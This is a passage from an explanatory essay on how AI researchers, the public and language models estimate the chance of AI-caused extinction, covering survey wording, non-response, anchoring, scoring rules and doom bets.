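The mean answer was only slightly lower with the century version's deadline (14.4 percent) than without it (16.2 percent), perhaps because many of the researchers expected any danger to arrive well within a hundred years. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047. They also may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

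The answers to the five-outcome question were more hopeful than you would expect from the extinction figures alone. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

The surveys do not clearly show whether researchers became more or less worried between 2022 and 2023, because the trend depends on the question. The mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. But the answers to the general and control versions barely changed.

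In a 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues list the respondents' median answers for the same five outcomes, from best to worst, as 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 percent. The 2 percent for "extremely bad" is lower than the 5 percent ESPAI found in both 2016 and 2022. Opinion probably didn't dip and recover so neatly, so differences in who replied may be a better explanation. Zhang's five medians add up to only 75 percent, although each respondent's answers were supposed to add up to 100. This can happen because the median respondent may be a different person for each outcome, so the five medians together aren't a typical researcher's forecast.

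### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

In 2023, the median answer to the general version was 5 percent and the mean was more than three times as high. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). An answer can be at most 5 percentage points below the median but up to 95 points above it, so answers above the median affect the mean far more than those below it.

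The 2024 results show how much. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent for a survey from December 2024, which is evidently ESPAI. In other words, a quarter of the respondents answered 1 percent or less, half answered 10 or less, and three quarters answered 25 or less. Suppose we sort the respondents from least to most worried and divide them into four equal groups. The average answer is at most 1 percent in the first group, 10 in the second and 25 in the third. Even if all three averages are as high as possible, an overall mean of 18.3 requires that

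(1 + 10 + 25 + x) / 4 = 18.3, so x = 37.2

where x is the average answer in the most worried group. If the other three averages are instead as low as possible (0, 1 and 10), x rises to 62.2. So the most worried quarter gave an average of somewhere between 37 and 62 percent, and they account for more than half of the mean. Without them, the mean would be 12 percent at most.

These respondents should still be included, because a quarter of the sample is too many to treat as outliers, and they may be right. But 18 percent is not a typical answer, since at least half of all respondents gave 10 percent or less.

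Medians can also mislead, by making a small change in opinion look large. Between 2023 and 2024 the median for the general version doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents had already answered 10 percent or more. If another 3 percent or so had said 10 instead of 5, the median would have been 10 percent that year. The median jumps like this because people like round numbers and few would answer 7 or 8. Across all three versions, the share answering at least 10 percent rose only from about 47 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2024.

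Kauk put the general version of the question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the title of his paper gives the result as 10 percent. This matches the researchers' median in 2024 but doesn't independently support it. The models probably learned from a lot of text about AI risk, some of which discusses these surveys.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023, people began to repeat the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In March of that year, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a version of the claim in a New York Times essay, citing a survey of more than 700 researchers. The figure must come from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, because the group didn't run its 2023 survey until October.

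That round had 738 respondents, but only 162 of them answered the control version, which had a median of 10 percent, so the "half" is about 81 people. Another 149 answered the general version, which had a median of 5 percent. Someone citing that version could have said just as truthfully that half of AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance.

With 162 answers, chance alone could easily shift the share by about eight percentage points in either direction. The 738 people were 17 percent of those contacted, so the 162 were only about 4 percent. The slogan also refers only to extinction, while the survey question included a permanent loss of control. A respondent who gave 1 percent to extinction and 9 percent to a permanent loss of control would have answered 10 percent, and under the slogan she would be counted as seeing a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The New York Times essay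 did mention disempowerment, in parentheses.

Few people answered that version, but 559 people in the same round answered the five-outcome question, and 48 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. This result supports the slogan's "nearly half", though for a vaguer event and on the assumption that someone builds high-level machine intelligence.

The much larger 2023 survey supports a more modest version of the claim. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the median answer was at least 5 percent for all four wordings. AI Impacts' summary of the results says that "a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more", which fits the 38 to 51 percent in the table.

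The slogan is better supported now than when it became popular. In the 2024 round, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, whichever version of the question they saw, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. It would be accurate to say that about half of the AI researchers who answered the survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. The words "who answered the survey" are necessary because nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply.

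### Surveys that don't ask for a probability

Other surveys of researchers ask questions that are easier to answer but harder to interpret. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked people who published at computational linguistics conferences whether it is "plausible" that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36 percent agreed. One person might call a 1 percent chance plausible, while another might use the word only for chances above 20 percent, so the result can't be converted into a probability. The catastrophe also differs from disempowerment, since humanity might recover from a nuclear war.

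A much larger survey seems at first to contradict ESPAI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, its account of the survey, answers "Our survey suggests not". Portfolio, apparently referring to the same survey, reports that only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry.

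The two results can both be correct, because the UCL question allows only one main worry. A researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of eventual disaster and worry more about the fake videos she sees every day. ESPAI respondents show the same pattern when they rate how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83 percent thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 and 43 percent for two scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals.

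Still, the contrast raises doubt about how firmly respondents hold the probabilities they give. It would be odd to worry less about a 10 percent chance that everyone dies than about fake videos. Some respondents may expect the catastrophe to come long after the thirty years are over, which the general and control versions of the question allow. Others may have written "10 percent" to mean that they can't rule it out. The UCL result is some evidence that researchers' day-to-day concerns don't follow from the probabilities they state, though it is poor evidence that they consider the risk negligible.

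A smaller survey that got some attention in November 2026 found that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This appears to be a survey by the technology news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that almost 40 percent of the researchers wanted development to slow down, so the rest of the majority presumably wanted it to stop.

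In ESPAI's 2024 round, by comparison, 34 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34 percent said faster progress would. Researchers may have turned against rapid development in the meantime, given the events of that summer, but the two results are not enough to show it. The questions differed, and Cybernews also accepted people whose work had appeared only as preprints. With 103 respondents, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

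The Cybernews respondents gave no probability of extinction. The closest they came was rating how plausible it was that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech reports that 30.4 percent found this very plausible, 33.3 percent somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent not at all plausible. "Major risk" could mean a high chance of a moderate disaster or a small chance of extinction.

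Of the respondents, 48.5 percent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, and 9.7 percent expected it to be extremely negative. The 9.7 percent is the share of respondents who expected an extremely negative outcome (ten people), not an estimate of its probability. Cybernews didn't ask the other 93 how likely they thought such an outcome was, and each might have said 1 percent or 40 percent.

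## How far do the answers depend on the wording and on who replies?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. When FRI asked people from the same sample again in a different format, the medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, respectively. Ezra Karger and colleagues published both results in their 2023 report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI held alongside the survey. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with FRI.

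### Percentages and "1 in X"

The first survey asked for a percentage. In the second, participants read the probabilities of ten events, including 1 in 2 for a fair coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | First answer divided by second |
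| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answers in the two formats differ by a factor of almost a million, but the AI figure was a similar share of the total in both, at 40 percent in one and 50 percent in the other. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the two risks compare but almost no sense of how large either one is.

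The smaller numbers aren't obviously better. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over a century. The graduates' 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes is less than a tenth of that, even after adjusting for the shorter period. It's hard to believe that they considered asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI and concluded that the total risk was so low.

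The experiment also changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether the format or the list of examples made the difference. One could separate them by giving some people the same examples as percentages (0.0003 percent for lightning) and others a "1 in X" question with only ordinary examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. Some respondents may also have misread the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people sometimes take a larger X for a larger risk, so that 1 in 700 seems more likely than 1 in 500. Anyone who made this mistake and wanted to report a very high risk would have typed a very large number.

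If AI researchers are as sensitive to the format as the graduates were, the 5 and 10 percent medians in ESPAI mean very little. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers answered 10 percent or more, and she says it would be strange if all of those answers were also confused attempts to write a tiny number. She accepts that many of the 0s and 1s probably stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them would not change the median and would hardly change the mean.

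This is a good reply if researchers have a definite number in mind before they see the question, but the graduates apparently didn't. Their median for extinction was 5 percent in one format, an answer Grace finds hard to explain if people really mean a tiny number. People from the same sample then gave a tiny number in the other format. Someone with only a vague feeling that extinction is "unlikely but possible" may answer 5 percent on a scale from 0 to 100, and one in millions after reading about lightning.

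Grace's other evidence is that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest. If a few examples of rare events could correct an inflated estimate, she would expect people who think more about the subject to come across them and lower their numbers. This makes it less likely that the percentages are a pure artefact, though people who already find the risk high have more reason to think about it.

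To her knowledge, the effect has been observed only once, among members of the public. Researchers who use probabilities every day may well be less affected, but even a sixth of the effect, measured in orders of magnitude, would turn 5 percent into 0.5 percent. Karger told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

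### Rounding, anchoring and unpacking

Psychologists have known for decades that how a question is asked can change the probability people give. At least three separate effects could matter here, and some could explain much more than others.

Rounding is the least dangerous of these problems. Someone who answers only in multiples of five is never more than 2.5 percentage points away from their real estimate, so rounding can turn 3 percent into 5 but can't turn one in a million into 5. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth, and his co-authors rounded the forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into coarser categories, scored them again and found that they were less accurate. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very small probabilities, where the gap between 2 and 5 percent can matter a great deal for policy. This is a problem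 for ESPAI because half of its answers are in that range.

People also answer "50 percent" to mean "I have no idea", as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 1999. If one respondent in twenty does this, those answers alone contribute 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number just seen, even an irrelevant one. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. A list of real probabilities is a much more persuasive anchor than an obviously irrelevant wheel, because readers can reasonably take it as a hint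 about what sort of answer to give.

Specialists can show such effects too, even when they answer questions in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus from medical experts, who marked their estimates on a line running from 0 to 1. When several estimates went on the same line, the experts seemed to space their marks so that they looked nice. Other methods failed too, because the experts struggled to imagine a hundred patients with a particular rare combination of features and found it hard to take seriously the hypothetical lotteries meant to reveal their beliefs. AI researchers would probably find it at least as hard to imagine a hundred Earths.

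The answer format can change the probabilities people give. AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people on arguments about AI risk, and PulseAugur's automatically written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, reports that their probabilities depended on whether they answered with a text box, a slider or buttons. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* found that, in a large survey of American households, the same people gave different probabilities for future inflation when they divided them among preset ranges than when they described scenarios. The gap was smaller for unemployment. Inflation is far more familiar than extinction, so it would be surprising if estimates of extinction were more stable.

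Unpacking means splitting an event into named parts, which usually raises the total probability that people give it. In a 1994 study, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the mean answer was 58 percent. Other students, asked about the parts separately, gave 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, a total of 73 percent. Naming heart disease and cancer reminded them of ways to die that the first group hadn't fully counted.

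This may explain why ESPAI respondents gave a higher probability of catastrophe when the question named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, than when it was about AI advances in general. In 2023 the means were 19.4 and 16.2 percent. Judging by the spread of answers to the general question, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, and there was a gap in the same direction in the 2022 survey. Someone who reads "future AI advances" may think of chatbots and medical scans, while "inability to control" describes how things could go wrong.

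Unpacking the good outcomes has the opposite effect. ESPAI's five-outcome question lists four alternatives to "extremely bad", and the mean probability for "extremely bad" was only 9 percent in 2023. This was despite respondents being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise the estimates of anyone who fears such machines. Part of the difference from questions about disempowerment may be that some people don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. But listing catastrophe as one of five outcomes also tends to produce a lower estimate than mentioning it alone.

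AI Impacts can't remove these effects, but it tries to measure them. It varied the wording of its questions and tested them on people who explained aloud what they thought the questions meant. Using words instead of numbers would make matters worse. Friedman recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent and wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". They meant that the chance wasn't very good, but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

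### A probability and a main worry

ESPAI mentions extinction to respondents and asks for a number, whereas the University College London survey let researchers describe their main worry in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs, while existential risk came to 3.4 percent.

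That category is narrower than the event in ESPAI, which includes a permanent loss of control. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately. The three categories total 8.4 percent, or less if some answers fell into more than one. So the familiar 3 percent understates how many researchers worry most about something like the ESPAI event, though even 8.4 percent is a small minority.

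Each person names only their main worry, so the share who name extinction doesn't limit what the median probability could be. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10 percent but worried most about misinformation, none would name extinction. If three put it at 90 percent and the other 97 at zero, three percent would name it, and the median would be zero.

The public shows the same gap between what people say when prompted and what comes to mind. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey found that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. The Existential Risk Observatory instead asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. In its latest result, only 24 percent of the US public mentioned AI, robots or computers. Similarly,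 *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that Americans and others broadly favour strong regulation of AI but rank it low when they compare it with other issues.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, as ESPAI does, treats them as able to see the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The second objection is unfair, since ESPAI publishes the whole distribution of answers. The first has some merit, because a researcher who has never seriously considered extinction has no existing belief to report. She makes up an answer when asked, and the experiments above show how easily the wording can influence it.

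Open questions also bias answers, because people tend to name whatever has been in the news or in their own work. Among the UCL respondents, only 5 percent of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who thought it wasn't. The survey took place in June and July 2024, so its results don't show what researchers would name after the events of 2026.

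### The people who didn't reply

A low response rate distorts a survey's results only if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't, but the lower the rate, the larger the possible distortion. In ESPAI's 2024 round, about 10 percent of the people contacted replied, and 51 percent of those who answered an extinction question gave a probability of at least 10 percent. From these figures alone, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if every non-respondent would have given a lower probability, to about 95 percent, if none would have.

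Response rates are also hard to compare across surveys because the published figures count different things. AI Impacts contrasts its own 15 percent in 2023 with 4 percent for the UCL survey, for which O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent. Of the 99,516 researchers invited to the UCL survey, 7.6 percent started it, 5.3 percent finished it and 4.3 percent were included in the analysis. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 15 percent answered at least one question and 14 percent reached the end. The fairest comparison is probably between the completion rates, 14 percent and 5.3 percent. ESPAI respondents were paid about $50 each, while UCL respondents were paid nothing. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a response rate of around 10 percent for a mailing the size of ESPAI's, so the 2024 figure is ordinary.

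If researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe were twice as likely to answer the 2024 survey as everyone else, their true share would be about 34 percent, not the 51 percent found among respondents. Nothing in the survey rules out this substantial correction. For the true share to be only 10 percent, worried researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply, with about half of them answering and only one in twenty of the others. That seems far-fetched, because the invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk.

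Some people do refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that asking people to assume high-level machine intelligence makes almost any answer sound alarming. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation simply because she doesn't answer requests for work from strangers. She suspects the respondents are more junior as a result.

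Grace thinks refusals like Dietterich's are uncommon. A tiny informal poll suggested that 10 percent of non-respondents might have skipped the survey because of their opinions about the subject, though she doubts the share is that high. If it were, and all of them would have given a probability below 10 percent, the share of people giving at least 10 percent in the 2024 survey would fall only from 51 percent to about 46 percent, provided the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied.

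Her best evidence against the opposite bias, that people who already fear AI were more likely to reply, comes from the respondents who had thought least about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, gave the same median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5 percent. People who have thought so little about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey to warn others about it.

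This finding largely rules out the idea that campaigners produced the median. But it makes wording a bigger problem, because the answers of people who have hardly thought about a question probably depend most on its wording. The finding also doesn't account for sceptics who had thought about the risk, dismissed it and ignored the survey.

AI Impacts also looked up public details of many non-respondents in 2023. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. If their mean estimate of extinction were five percentage points below the men's, correcting for their lower response rate would reduce the overall mean by less than 0.2 points. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also replied less often, and their median probabilities of extinction were higher, so correcting for them would raise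 the result. Using different logos on the 2022 invitations, including that of MIRI, a group known for its warnings about AI, made no clear difference to the response rate.

### Audiences that chose themselves

Selection can have a much larger effect than any AI Impacts found in its own data. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in the study of existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, which was the median answer to ESPAI's general question in 2023.

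A low number from such a group would be surprising, since many of them chose their careers because they thought the risk was high. But they may also know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, so this selection doesn't prove them wrong. The question also wasn't limited to AI, and one respondent expected most of the danger to come from things like a nuclear war. Others disagreed about what disempowerment means. One wouldn't count a future in which humans deliberately handed control to AI successors that shared many of their values. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

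The audience at a Harvard book talk gave still higher numbers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

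The median answer was already in the range of 40 to 60 percent before the talk began. Much of this must be due to who turned up. Before the event, 93 percent of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 percent of 273 undergraduates agreed with the same statement when the Harvard Undergraduate Association surveyed them in 2024.

The question differed from ESPAI's as well. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were conditional probabilities that leave out most of what governments might do. They chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. Only two ranges were below 20 percent, and the middle one, from 40 to 60 percent, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", so people with no particular view could easily have chosen it. Someone who thought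 the risk was one in a million had to choose the same range as someone who thought it was 4 percent.

After the event the median moved up to the 60 to 80 percent range, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the audience didn't change their answer. Of the 35 people who did, 29 moved up. Newcomers were the most likely to move. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, compared with seven of the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to report more concern after the talk. Without a comparison group that heard something else, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments.

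People changed their minds less in AI Impacts' experiment with written arguments. PulseAugur reports that participants' estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percent when they saw only arguments for concern, and that participants lowered their estimates more often than they raised them when they also saw counterarguments.

### Asking the machines

Non-response was not a problem when Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 language models on 6 November 2026. Their median answer was 10.0 percent and their mean 10.2. The middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than the 0 to 70 percent among AI researchers in 2023.

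Agreement among many sources is impressive only if they reached their conclusions separately. If 241 newspapers print the same agency report, they provide one piece of evidence. Statisticians express this with an effective sample size, the number of fully independent opinions that would be worth as much as the related ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of opinions and r is the correlation between their errors. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 241 / 121, or about 2. Nobody knows the true correlation, but the models learned from overlapping collections of text, and many of their developers use similar methods to shape how they answer. A high value is therefore likely.

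Kauk used ESPAI's question word for word, so the models' training data may have included both the question and its published results. The explanations in 18 percent of the answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and other answers may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. The models may also have picked up the 10 percent figure from people who had been repeating it since 2023 as the opinion of "half of AI researchers". They can't simply have copied the 10 percent median from ESPAI's latest round, because AI Impacts published it only in September 2026 and half of the models came out before 5 March.

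Some of the differences between models are harder to explain as copying. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0 percent among the cheapest to 13.2 percent among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The higher estimates may reflect a better grasp of the danger, or more learned from the literature that warns about it. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, though their estimates were closer together. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best guess and mainly raised the upper end of its plausible range.

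Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer stays the same, which would be a much better test of independence than adding more models. Varying the question would be easier. He used a single English prompt that asked for a probability between 0 and 1, so his results don't show whether the models would give a number hundreds of thousands of times smaller, as the college graduates did, if the prompt mentioned lightning and asked for "1 in X".

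## How can honest forecasts be rewarded if nobody would be left to collect?

AI Impacts pays its respondents about $50 whatever they answer, so a researcher who writes down the first number that comes to mind earns as much as one who thinks for an hour. Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to think harder by rewarding accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting their true credence. This works well for elections and oil prices, but after extinction nobody could pay the forecasters who turned out to be right.

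### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the measure of error from Joyce's accuracy argument, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. Someone who says 10 percent scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If a forecaster's true credence is q and she reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

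Her report doesn't affect the last term, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. She therefore does best by reporting honestly, which makes the rule proper.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Her expected score is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression as p increases is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is again lowest at p = q.

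The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize a false report. The table shows the expected scores of someone who believes the probability is 10 percent. Logarithmic scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| What she reports | Expected Brier score | Cost of the false report | Expected logarithmic score | Cost of the false report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0900 | – | 0.33 | – |
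| 1% | 0.0981 | 0.0081 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | infinite | infinite |

Suppose a sponsor pays a forecaster $100 minus $100 times her Brier score. If she believes the risk is 10 percent, reporting 1 percent costs her 81 cents on average, and many people would accept that loss to avoid looking like an alarmist. The Brier score also gives her almost no reason to distinguish 1 percent from one in a million, although the college graduates' answers differed by more than that when the format changed. The logarithmic score is much better here, but its penalty is infinite if she reports zero and the event happens. No sponsor can collect that, so any real contest has to cap the penalty, and with a cap, a forecaster whose credence is low enough does best by reporting zero.

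All of this assumes that the forecaster is paid whether or not humanity survives. If she is paid only when it survives, the first term of each formula disappears. The expected Brier penalty becomes (1 − q)p² and the logarithmic one −(1 − q) ln(1 − p), and both are lowest at p = 0. To minimize her expected penalty, she should then report zero whether she thinks doom is 90 percent likely or hardly possible.

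Reputations have the same problem. If people are still around in September 2036 to compare forecasts, LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent will score better than Hubinger's of more than 10 percent. Hubinger's would score better only if nobody were left to compare them.

Paying part of the reward in advance can fix this, at least in theory. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p, and the sponsor pays her $100 × (2p − p²) today and $100 × (1 − 2p) later if humanity survives. If she reports 10 percent, she gets $19 now and $80 later. If she reports zero, she gets nothing now and $100 later. If her true credence is 10 percent, the honest report is worth 19 + 0.9 × 80 = $91 to her and the report of zero is worth $90. The honest report is again the better choice, but only by a dollar, and only if she values a dollar today the same as a dollar later.

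### Bets paid in advance

A bet can use the same trick. An optimist gives a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if humanity survives to an agreed date. Ignoring interest, a pessimist with credence q breaks even when she repays

100 / (1 − q)

With a credence of 10 percent, she should accept repaying up to about $111. At 1 percent the limit is $101, and at 50 percent it is $200. So the largest repayment she will accept should reveal her credence.

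This bet is also a loan. At 3 percent interest, $100 grows to about $134 in ten years, so even someone with no fear of AI should accept repaying that much. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of AI disempowering humanity within those ten years should accept repaying up to 134 / 0.9, or about $149, which amounts to 4.1 percent interest a year. But a person who is short of cash might accept that rate without having heard of AI risk, and a lender who sees a 10 percent chance that the borrower won't repay would also ask for $149.

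The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2017) explains, he paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would therefore win even if people survived but permanently lost control to AI, so the bet is about extinction and not severe disempowerment.

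If Yudkowsky could neither borrow nor invest at interest, accepting these terms would imply a credence of at least 50 percent. But the money doubles over thirteen years, which is a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of about 5.5 percent a year. The minimum credence that makes the bet worthwhile depends heavily on the real rate he could get elsewhere:

| Real interest rate elsewhere | Minimum credence in doom by 2030 |
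| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. Another reader suspected that Yudkowsky's risk of default was related to his belief in the danger. This is a problem because a pessimist benefits from the $100 only by spending it before the end, and someone who expects no future has little reason to save for the repayment.

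Yudkowsky's explanation makes the bet even harder to read as a forecast. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he jokingly tried to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

Caplan later made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world hasn't ended by the same date in 2030. The money has to double in less time than in the first bet, so Colbourn's bet is stronger evidence of fear. Doubling it over seven years, for example, would take a real rate of 10.4 percent a year, more than most people pay on a mortgage. But $250 is a small enough sum that someone might pay it just to draw attention to a cause.

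### Can interest rates show what investors believe?

Anyone who buys a government bond is in roughly the optimist's position in Caplan's bet. They hand over money now and can enjoy the repayment only if they are alive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on this basis that if investors expected powerful AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to make them rich. In a simple version of the standard model,

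real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The three economists pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

Under the formula, a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, so if every investor agreed with Hubinger's number, ten-year real rates would be about one percentage point higher. On a 30-year bond, the same 10 percent adds only 0.35 points a year. A 90 percent chance of extinction within 30 years would add more than seven points. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't share the most extreme views, but they don't help much in judging whether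 investors believe the 10 percent figure.

Other forces can easily hide an effect of one point or less. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve governor Stephen Miran thought recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was strongly pushing down the natural rate of interest.

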